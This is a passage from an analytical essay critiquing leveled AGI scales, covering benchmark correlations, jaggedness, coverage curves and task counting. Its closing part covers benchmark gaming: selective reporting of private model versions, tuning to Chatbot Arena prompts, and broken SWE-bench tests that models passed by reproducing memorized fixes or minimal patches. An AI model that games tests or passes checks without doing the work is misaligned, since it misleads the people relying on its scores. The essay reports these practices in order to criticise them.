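The samples are too small to establish this. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot test the result for the last period with only four models and four benchmarks. He puts more trust in a five-benchmark comparison of the middle two periods. The share fell from 92 to 77 percent in that comparison, which he calls a real divergence between models. But each figure is based on seven models, so a few unusual ones could change it a lot.

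Krakauer's significance tests give stronger evidence for the general factor than for its decline. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and repeated the analysis to see how large a first component could arise by chance. The real first component exceeded the 99th percentile of the shuffled results in all seven data sets, while a second component never exceeded the 95th. When he added models one at a time to a growing pool, the first component's share on the four-benchmark set stayed above 90 percent. A separate test found a change in early 2024, but he warns that it is hard to interpret because successive pools contain mostly the same models.

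Part of the decline in the share may come from the benchmarks becoming too easy rather than from models becoming more specialized. Once leading models score close to 100 percent on a test, their scores differ too little to correlate strongly with anything else. Krakauer warns that this makes a benchmark useless for factor analysis, but his comparison uses the same four benchmarks even for the period when the strongest models were approaching the maximum scores.

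Two of Krakauer's other arguments for specialization have similar problems. He reports that the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 when a single factor accounts for everything, rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models entered the five-benchmark data. But his results for all 19 models imply a value of about 1.2, the figure he also gives elsewhere in the paper.

He also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. However, the method itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in his general factor, so after he removes it, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If a model's remainder is well above zero on one benchmark,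 it must be below zero on at least one other. If the remainders have equal variance, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is very close to the −0.24 he found.

The pattern among the pairs is more informative than the average. Scores in competition mathematics correlated with those in graduate-level science, and scores on simple arithmetic problems correlated with those in coding. The same groupings appear after Krakauer removes the time trend, when all the correlations are positive. Models may well differ in which group they are stronger in, but the data do not show that improving at coding makes a model worse at science.

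### Weights and causes

A general factor puts every system in a single order, but that doesn't make its weights the right ones. The method gives more weight to tests that correlate with the other tests in the set, regardless of how important they are. In Krakauer's five-benchmark set, the weights are almost equal, ranging from 0.44 to 0.46, so a model's factor score is close to a plain average of its rescaled results. When he adds MMLU-Pro, which leaves nine models with complete data, the weight of HumanEval, a coding test, drops to 0.20. The larger set therefore counts coding much less, even though nobody decided that coding was less important.

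It is unclear whether different broad sets of benchmarks would rank AI systems as consistently as different test batteries rank people. Krakauer emphasizes that adding one model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the general factor by 6.4 degrees, but this is a small change, since the two sets of weights are still almost parallel (their cosine is 0.99). The choice of benchmarks seems to matter more than the choice of models, at least in his data. To settle the question, researchers would have to build separate batteries covering different abilities and compare the rankings.

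A correlation between test scores also does not show what causes it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that explains the pattern. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can appear without the capacity, because general factors arise easily when tests draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. If two tests each use 50 mental skills and have 20 in common, people who are good at those 20 will tend to do well on both. Other theories attribute the pattern to abilities that help each other develop.

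AI systems' scores on different tests may also be correlated for other reasons. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimize their models for well-known benchmarks. A large budget could also raise a model's scores on several tests in different ways, such as by paying for more data for one and better practice problems for another. He argues that some of the structure in the correlations comes from the models' shared architecture, but a correlation matrix cannot separate that influence from the others.

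The cause of the correlations matters a great deal for predicting an untested ability, though not much for summarizing how existing models did on existing tests. If a single capacity produced them, a high score would be good evidence of strength elsewhere. If shared training material produced them, a high score would be good evidence only about abilities that the material covers.

### Comparing models with people

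The Levels of AGI compare systems with people, so they would have a problem even if there were a perfect general factor among models. Suppose three models have the following results, in standard deviations above or below the human average.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +1 | −2 |
| Model 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Model 3 | +3 | 0 |

The models form a perfect order because each one dominates those before it, and a single factor accounts for all of the variance between them. But Models 1 and 2 are better than the average person at mathematics and worse at visual reasoning, so there is no dominance in either direction between them and the average person. This can't be seen from a general factor computed from models alone, because the data include no people.

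Researchers call this kind of unevenness jaggedness. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a 2023 field experiment with management consultants found that AI improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Even a change in phrasing or formatting may turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A model can therefore be very good on average and still hard to rely on.

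Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to people. Individuals are uneven too, so the baseline is a group, and a model with the same peaks and valleys as the group counts as smooth. For each task they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result at a limit such as 3 in either direction, to stop a few extreme scores from dominating. The list of results is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, *J*:

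*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *z*ᵢ is the capped result on task *i*, and *z̄* is the average of those results. A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people on every task or equally far below them on every task.

In the two-task example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives it an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's index is 0.91, and Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that Gemini's abilities are becoming smoother.

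The example also shows a weakness of the index, which depends partly on each test's maximum score. Given the human average and spread used in the example, a perfect score on AIME's 15 questions is only 2.50 standard deviations above average, and a perfect score on the puzzles is 1.57 above. A model that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have an index of about 0.47 instead of 0. A model near the maximum score on its best task also has little room to improve there, so its profile can look smoother simply because the test is too easy.

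Researchers know little about jaggedness across a full range of abilities. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) says the systematic study of jaggedness is at an early stage. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that jaggedness comes from missing capabilities, including metacognition, common sense and the ability to update knowledge, but presents this as a presumption. If the suggestion is right, models might become less jagged as developers fill these gaps. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they say a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

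### How levels order jagged systems

A leveled scale can still be consistent with dominance. Morris and colleagues' original rule for the Levels of AGI gives a system the highest level it reaches on most tasks. Their jaggedness paper instead describes the level as a minimum of general capability, which the system exceeds in its areas of strength. Under either rule, a system that dominates another cannot receive a lower level.

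The two rules give different results for systems that have a few serious weaknesses. A system that is Competent at nine tasks and Emerging at the tenth is Competent on most tasks, but its strict floor is Emerging. Counting tasks lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, while a strict floor does not. An evaluator has to choose between them for a reason outside the data, such as whether one weak ability could make the system fail at real work. Both rules therefore extend the partial order through a decision about what matters, as expected from the third premise.

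Morris and colleagues think that a highly jagged system could transform parts of society long before its floor reaches AGI. If so, ranking systems by floor could place one with great economic influence below a more balanced one with little. For this reason, they recommend reporting jaggedness alongside the level.

Burnell and colleagues come closer to avoiding weights. They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten of their faculties. It outscores a hypothetical person with exactly median scores on every faculty, so no weighting could rank that person higher. Claiming this of a system is stronger than claiming a good average, and easier to refute, because one score below the median disproves it.

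A system that scores just above the median on all ten faculties may outperform far fewer than half of all people on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least 50 percent of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half that it outperforms at memory need not be the half that it outperforms at reasoning. If scores followed a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, only about 9 percent of people would be below the median on all ten, and everyone else would be better than the system on at least one.

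### The distances between levels

Even if researchers agreed on an order, the levels would be unevenly spaced. If skill follows a normal distribution, the 90th percentile (Expert) is 1.28 standard deviations above the 50th (Competent), and the 99th (Exceptional) is 1.05 standard deviations above the 90th.

The step from Competent to Expert is 40 percentile points, while the step from Expert to Exceptional is only 9. A system that has just become Expert has covered 82 percent of the distance from Competent to Exceptional in percentile points, but 55 percent in standard deviations. Neither figure measures true progress, since the normal curve is only an assumption about how to space people out. If the best programmers are much further ahead of the rest than a normal curve allows, the second step might be the larger one for programming.

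Superhuman, the top level, has no fixed position because the best performance in a group depends partly on the group's size. On a normal curve, the top person in 1,000 is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, the top person in a million about 4.8, and the top person in eight billion about 6.3. No one has enough data to check that skill follows the curve that far out, and the record can change when someone new takes up the activity. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in their sample partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

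The bottom of the scale is no better defined. The Emerging level starts at the performance of an unskilled person, whose position among skilled adults varies from task to task. Someone who speaks no French is far below every French speaker, but someone who has never written an advertisement may do better than some professionals. So even if every rating were correct, an advance of one level every two years would be weak evidence that AI progress is steady.

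### What the driving levels were meant to show

SAE International's driving-automation levels, the precedent for the Levels of AGI, depend on how a driver and a system divide the work of driving:

- **Level 0:** the driver does all of it.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, while the driver watches the road.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving, but a person must take over when it asks.
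- **Level 4:** the system handles such emergencies itself, within limited conditions.
- **Level 5:** the system can drive wherever a typical driver could.

SAE International (2021) classifies its levels of driving automation as "nominal, rather than ordinal" and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. The numbers imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3.

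In one of SAE's examples, airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because they need no human backup on a fixed, protected route. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is technically much harder to build. SAE explains that the division of work between human and system is separate from the conditions in which the system can operate, but that the standard combines both into one set of levels for simplicity.

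Calling the driving levels "nominal" is arguably too strong, because they do have an order of a kind. From Level 0 to Level 4, the system takes over more and more of the driving, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can do so. A regulator might reasonably care about this order, but it reflects how much responsibility a system takes on and doesn't show which system is more capable.

The driving levels also differ from DeepMind's Levels of AGI in how a system gets its rating. A Levels of AGI rating is supposed to depend on performance, whereas SAE's levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and express what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. A Level 5 feature that fails on one road does not automatically drop to Level 4. SAE does not think any complete set of tests could verify a level.

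The precedent therefore supports only part of the case for AGI levels. It suggests that numbered categories can give engineers and regulators a common vocabulary, which is the main benefit Morris and colleagues claim for it, but it provides no evidence that one sequence of numbers can rank systems by overall ability. The precedent is more like DeepMind's separate autonomy scale, which also describes how a person and a machine share a task.

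SAE's treatment of operating conditions may be the more useful model. For Levels 1 to 4, SAE says an accurate description of a feature must give both its level and the conditions it was designed for, such as low-speed freeway traffic. The equivalent for AI would be a level and the tasks and conditions it applies to, much like the mix of ratings that Morris and colleagues want developers to include in a model's documentation.

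## Breadth and depth: two quantities in one level

Even if researchers agreed to weight every cognitive task equally, a level would still combine a system's depth on each task with its breadth across tasks. Morris and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions in "Levels of AGI", but their grid has only two values for breadth, narrow and general, so breadth cannot distinguish one general system from another. A general system's level is the depth it reaches on "most" tasks, so the level depends on both quantities, and someone who knows only the level cannot work out either one.

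Even specialists confuse the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe Competent, Expert and the levels above them as higher levels of generality, although the grid presents them as levels of performance. *Defining AI Agents* does the same. The framework's wording encourages this, since Morris and colleagues write that a system passing most of a benchmark at some performance level has "the associated level of generality".

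### The coverage curve

A coverage curve shows breadth and depth separately. For each percentile *p* of skilled adults, it gives the share of tasks, *C*(*p*), on which a system reaches at least that percentile. *C*(50) is the share of tasks on which the system is at least Competent, *C*(90) the share on which it is at least Expert, and *C*(99) the share on which it is at least Exceptional. The curve never rises as *p* increases, because a system that reaches the 90th percentile on a task has also reached the 50th.

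An evaluator turns the curve into a level by choosing a required share of tasks and finding the highest threshold at which the curve is at or above that share. Suppose there are two systems, A and B. System A is Competent or better on 90 percent of tasks, including 10 percent on which it is Expert, and Emerging on the rest. System B is Exceptional on 60 percent of tasks and Emerging on the rest.

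| | Competent or better | Expert or better | Exceptional or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| System B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If "most" means at least half, A is at Level 2 and B is at Level 4. If it means at least three quarters, A stays at Level 2 but B falls to Level 1.

The order reverses because the two curves cross, with A's higher at the 50th percentile and B's higher at the 90th. If one system's curve were at least as high as the other's at every threshold, that system would never rank lower, whatever the required share. Whenever each system has the higher curve at some threshold, one required share puts the first system ahead and another puts the second ahead.

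Much smaller differences than system B's have the same effect, which matters because a defender of levels could reasonably doubt that anything as extreme as B will exist. Suppose system C is at least Competent on 80 percent of tasks and at least Expert on 40 percent, while system D is at least Competent on 70 percent and at least Expert on 55 percent, and neither is Exceptional on many tasks. If "most" means half, D is at Level 3 and C is at Level 2. If it means three quarters, C stays at Level 2 and D falls to Level 1.

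This problem is distinct from the one about ordering abilities. If one system dominates another on every task, its coverage curve is at least as high everywhere. The converse is false, because the curve shows how many tasks a system does well but not which ones. If people accept that tasks are interchangeable, coverage curves can therefore rank some pairs that dominance cannot, but they still cannot rank pairs like A and B.

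Systems at the same level can also differ greatly. If "most" means half, Level 2 includes both a system at the 89th percentile on every task and one that matches the median skilled adult on 51 percent of tasks and an unskilled person on the rest.

### What "most tasks" means

Morris and colleagues waver between requiring a majority of tasks and requiring a very high share. They write, "We hesitate to specify the number or percentage of tasks", and mention only one figure, 90 percent, as an example of a possible rule. The choice matters a great deal for systems A and B.

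| Required share of tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Three quarters | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| 90 percent | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| 95 percent | Level 1 | Level 1 |

Morris and colleagues let a system fall short on some tasks because people are uneven too, but that does not determine how many failures to allow. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, and few people reach the median in more than a handful of skilled fields. An accountant may be better than half of all accountants and half of all drivers, but she is probably well below the median translator, programmer or illustrator. By the grid's percentiles, most people would probably rate as Emerging. To rate them as Competent, an evaluator would have to set the required share of tasks far below a majority.

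The figure would have to depend on the purpose of the rating. An employer who can send difficult cases to a person might accept a system that fails on a quarter of tasks. A regulator asking whether a system could run a company unaided might reject one that fails on 5 percent. Both could use the same coverage curve but would assign different levels.

### How the counting of tasks changes the share

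The share of tasks a system passes also depends on what counts as one task. Suppose the benchmark in the example has ten tasks, and B is Exceptional on six of them, including programming. If the testers replace the programming task with ten tasks, one for each of ten programming languages, and B is Exceptional on all of them, it passes 15 of 19 tasks, or 79 percent. That is enough for Level 4 even if "most" means three quarters. If the testers instead split one of B's weak tasks into ten, B passes 6 of 19, or 32 percent, and falls to Level 1 even if "most" means half.

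Adding tasks can have the same effect. Morris and colleagues want a living benchmark that grows over time, and testers have good reason to add tasks that current systems fail. If B passes 60 tasks out of 100 and the testers add 25 that it fails, its pass rate drops from 60 to 48 percent. Under the majority rule, B would fall from Level 4 to Level 1 even though it had not become worse at anything.

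How general an agent looks depends on how its tasks are grouped as well as how they are counted. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that answer the same 24 questions and both average 62.5 percent. When the questions are grouped into six tasks, the first agent scores above zero on every task and the second scores zero on two, so the first looks more general. But when the same questions are grouped into four subject areas, the first agent gets every question in one area wrong.

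*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no natural grouping or weighting of tasks, because there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities. It adds that comparing a system with people does not supply such a distribution, because human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of environments and cultures. Morris and colleagues' principle of ecological validity partly addresses this by limiting the benchmark to tasks that people value, but it does not determine whether the benchmark should list programming as one task or ten.

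The freedom to choose tasks is a particular concern when a developer rates its own system. Aguilera Briones observes that the party claiming to have AGI often picks the tasks and can enlarge or narrow the set afterwards. That party then controls both the claim and the standard, though the reported performance may still be accurate. Aguilera Briones also takes seriously the pragmatic defense that a system producing expert-grade work across a wide span of paid cognitive jobs is general in every way that matters in practice. This defense works best for systems far from the threshold. If a system is Expert on 98 percent of a long and varied list, few sensible ways of recounting the tasks would bring it below a majority, but a recount matters a lot for a system at 55 percent.

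### Grading breadth separately

One repair is to give breadth more than two values. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, and they make it one of four properties in a profile of an AI agent, alongside autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its environment. Their grades are as follows:

| Grade | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
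| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

These grades distinguish a Go program from a car that handles a range of driving tasks, whereas both would count as narrow on the DeepMind grid. A system also doesn't get a higher breadth grade merely for improving at what it already does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, receives the same grade as ChatGPT-3.5, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit it with stronger reasoning and a greater ability to pursue complex goals.

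An agent reaches G.4 if it can "successfully operate" across most domains, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say how well it must perform to succeed. The grades of systems A and B depend on that threshold. Suppose that each domain contains the same number of tasks and that a system is equally good at all the tasks in a domain. If success means matching the median skilled adult, A succeeds in 90 percent of domains and B in 60 percent, so both are G.4. If it means reaching the 90th percentile, B is still G.4, but A succeeds in only 10 percent of domains and is G.3 at best. If matching an unskilled person is enough, both are G.5. A scale that grades systems by either breadth or depth therefore has to specify how much of the other it requires. G.4 also uses the word "majority", which raises the problem of counting again.

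*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) keeps the DeepMind grid but adds a "Broad" column between Narrow and General. The new column fits systems like B, which does far too many tasks to be narrow in the ordinary sense but may do too few to be general. The paper focuses on "specialized generalists", which outperform 90 percent of human experts at something and are at least as good as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. The first of its three stages requires this expertise in one domain, the second requires competence in about 20 percent of typical tasks, and the third requires expert performance on about 90 percent.

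This scheme uses two points on the coverage curve instead of one, since each stage also sets a standard for general ability. A is Expert on 10 percent of tasks, so it belongs at the first stage. B easily passes the 20 percent mark for the second stage, but that stage also requires at least median skill across "a broad spectrum of tasks". B qualifies if 60 percent of tasks is a broad spectrum and otherwise stays at the first stage with A. Zhang and colleagues take the 20 percent figure from the 80/20 rule, assuming that a fifth of all skills would cover nearly four fifths of typical situations, but they provide no data on whether skills are distributed this way.

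### A numerical measure of generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replace the level with two numbers. They start from a curve *ψ*(*h*), which is an agent's average success on tasks of difficulty *h*. Its capability, *Ψ*, is the area under the curve:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

They then calculate a second quantity, *M*, which gives more weight to success on difficult tasks, and use it to define the agent's spread, *S*, and its generality, *Γ*:

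*M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²)

*Γ* = 1/*S*

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty *d* and nothing beyond it has *Ψ* = *d* and *M* = *d*²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If an agent fails some easy tasks and solves an equal amount of harder ones instead, its capability stays the same but its spread increases. By this measure, a weak system can be more general than a very capable one.

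Difficulty can come from the task itself, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember, or from percentiles in a reference group. With percentiles, *ψ*(*h*) is the coverage curve, and capability is the system's average percentile over all tasks. 2*M* is the average of its squared percentiles, so spread is the standard deviation of its percentiles.

We can calculate these numbers for A and B by treating Emerging as the 0th percentile and assuming each system only just reaches its level on every task.

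| | Capability (*Ψ*) | Spread (*S*) | Generality (*Γ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 49.0 | 20.2 | 0.049 |
| System B | 59.4 | 48.5 | 0.021 |

B is more capable and A is more general. This comparison doesn't require defining "most", and it describes the difference between the systems better than any of the levels does. It doesn't determine which system is closer to AGI, because that depends on how generality is weighed against capability.

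The metric has some familiar weaknesses. When difficulties are percentiles, the spread closely resembles the jaggedness index that Morris, Altman and colleagues proposed in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, which is also a standard deviation across tasks. Averaging percentiles also assumes that they are evenly spaced. Suppose we instead measure difficulty in standard deviations of skill on a normal curve, starting from an unskilled person's performance. If that person is more than about 4.2 standard deviations below the median skilled adult, A overtakes B in capability, because B's failures then count for more. A's lead in generality holds under any spacing that keeps the levels in order.

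The metric also still depends on how tasks are counted. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intend it to be independent of how testers divide tasks into subject areas, and it needs no such division. But *ψ*(*h*) is an average over the tasks at each difficulty, so if ten of them are variations on one problem, that problem dominates the average.

Their experiments suggest that capability and generality vary separately. They gave 496 people 23 maze problems and found a correlation of 0.03 between capability and normalized generality, a version of the measure that ranges from −1 to 1. On a letter-series completion test, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability scores but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved some difficult series that followed the kind of pattern they could handle but failed easy ones that did not.

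Across all of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' data sets, the correlation ranged from −0.32 to 0.92. The highest value came from an object-recognition experiment, and they warn that the experiment's design may have caused the correlation. Several of the data sets each cover only one kind of problem, such as mazes or chess, so they are weaker evidence about breadth across the whole range of cognitive tasks.

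### Requiring a minimum in every family

A scale can also avoid defining "most" by requiring a system to pass in every kind of task. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, divides tasks into families such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. Each family has several test batteries, and a system's score for the family is its lowest score on any battery. The system reaches a level only if its score in every family passes the threshold for that level, and still passes after testers make controlled changes to the tests and their environment.

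Suppose the tasks in the example fall into ten equal families, with A's weak tasks making up one family and B's making up four. If a level requires a system to pass every family, both systems are Emerging. This rule prevents B from earning a high level with four serious gaps, but it also gives A the same level as B when A has only one. If A's weak tasks were instead spread across the families, A could be Competent, as long as the strong tasks in each battery made up for the weak ones. The result depends on how the tester divides the tasks into families and batteries.

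Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, published about two weeks earlier, uses a more lenient rule. Its generality score is based on the share of families in which a system's average result meets the threshold, so A would pass nine families and B six. Each family must contain at least five tasks, which reduces the effect of one lucky result. But averaging within a family can hide a weakness, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same criticism of averages across abilities.

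One advantage of a strict minimum over a share is that nobody can raise a system's level by listing its strengths many times. If testers divide a family into ten parts and the system does equally well on each, its lowest result stays the same. However, a longer list can lower the level by exposing new weaknesses or creating more chances for error. Suppose a system is good enough in every family but has a 5 percent chance of failing each family's test through bad luck. If the errors are independent, it passes all the tests 60 percent of the time with ten families and 8 percent of the time with fifty.

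*The Geometry of Benchmarks* analyzes no data and leaves the thresholds for each family open, so it is unknown how these rules would treat real systems. Chojecki regards the full list of family results as the primary measure and the levels as a way to make that list easier to act on.

### Reporting the mixture of levels

Defenders of the Levels of AGI can reply that Morris and colleagues never meant the overall level to be reported alone, since they also want developers to document a model's mixture of levels. System A's documentation would show 10 percent of tasks at Emerging, 80 percent at Competent and 10 percent at Expert, while system B's would show 40 percent at Emerging and 60 percent at Exceptional.

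This is a good reply, because the mixture contains the same information as the coverage curve at the level thresholds. Adding up the shares from the top level down gives the curve, and readers can then apply whatever required share suits their purpose. The objection therefore applies much more to the single label than to the framework as a whole. Readers who have the mixture learn only one more thing from the label, which is the required share its author preferred. But a headline or a contract might give only the label, and readers cannot reconstruct the mixture from that.

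Documentation of this kind would also have to list the tasks, since two developers could publish different mixtures for equally good systems if one counted programming ten times. Many users would need more than percentages. A hospital considering system B would need to know whether diagnosis was among the 60 percent of tasks at which it is Exceptional or the 40 percent at which it is no better than an unskilled person.

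## Gaming: when a level depends on a benchmark score

Even a developer that reports a full mixture of levels usually bases each rating on a benchmark. The third objection to leveled scales is that developers can raise a benchmark score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, and that levels give them a reason to do so.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an essay on audits of British universities, gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

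*Performance targets*, a web page on public management, gives an example from the English health service. In 2005 family doctors had a target of offering every patient an appointment within two working days. Many met it by no longer booking appointments more than two or three days ahead. The figures improved, but patients who wanted to book for the following week were worse off.

A benchmark score can overstate differences in ability and still be useful. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its ability and a gap, which includes luck, memorized answers and familiarity with the test. If ability and the gap are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance, we would expect a model that scores 10 points above average to be only 5 points above average in ability.

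El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing a score higher depends on how often very large gaps occur between the score and the real goal. If they are common enough, raising the score eventually does nothing for the goal (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or harms it (a "strong" one). Leaked answers can produce such gaps because they can lift a mediocre model close to a perfect score.

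Developers can raise a score without a matching gain in ability, for example by training on the test's items, tuning a model to its format, reporting only the best of many attempts, or exploiting faulty scoring.

### Tuning to a test's format

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The prompts keep changing, so memorizing answers helps less than it would on a fixed test. But a developer can still train a model on the kinds of prompts that Arena users write and the kinds of answers they prefer.

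In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps a model. They trained several versions on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. It did little to improve performance on other tasks.

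Some of this gain may be real, since people send such prompts to chatbots and want answers they like. But it is weak evidence of general ability, which a level is supposed to describe. Developers also have very unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with publicly released weights received 29.7 percent combined.

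### Reporting the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena also let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March of that year. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose in their paper.

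To test how much private testing can help a developer's score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a developer who could choose would have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, although some of that difference may reflect their quality. The team's simulations also show a benefit from private testing, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

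To calculate the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose a developer tests *n* equally good versions, and each score equals the true level plus independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that every score is less than *x* standard deviations above the true level is Φ(*x*)^*n*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance for a single score. With 27 versions, the best score has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 2.00 standard deviations too high.

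| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85*σ* |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* |
| 27 | 2.00*σ* |
| 100 | 2.51*σ* |

If the margin for the first Aya-Vision-8B copy is a 95 percent interval, *σ* is about 11 points. The best of 27 such copies would then score about 22 points too high, which is more than the gap between the two identical copies.

Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. If every pair of scores has noise with correlation *ρ*, the average excess is √(1 − *ρ*) times the figure in the table. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. They found 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they resampled the subjects of one of the two benchmarks.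 With 27 versions, those values would reduce the excess from 2.0 standard deviations to about 1.5 or 0.6.

Developers can have honest reasons for testing many versions. They often finish with several candidates and have to choose one, and if the candidates really differ, the highest scorer is more likely to be a good one. The bias comes from publishing the same score they used to choose.

Many leaderboard positions would mean little even without this bias. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that in 391 of them the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing.

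### Faulty scoring and leaked solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source software. A model receives a problem description and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check the model's changes. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

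OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description did not specify. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond the description, such as fixes for three bugs when it covered only one.

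The audit concentrated on problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full set. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6 percent, not far above the best score at the time.

These faulty tests are not in themselves gaming, but they reward memorization. They reject correct solutions, which lowers the score of a model that works only from the description, whereas a model trained on the original fix may reproduce the function name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about when that parameter first appeared.

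OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given little more than a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new code from the fix and its line numbers. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure added to their scores.

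OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249.

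Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. For example, tests that check too little accept incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1 percent. A developer could exploit such tests by training a model to do only the minimum needed to pass.

The best models scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70 percent. A model at 80.3 percent must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through incomplete fixes, good guesses or memory. Neither audit shows that a developer exploited the faults on purpose, but in both cases the score is a poor guide to how well a model programs.

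### What a threshold adds

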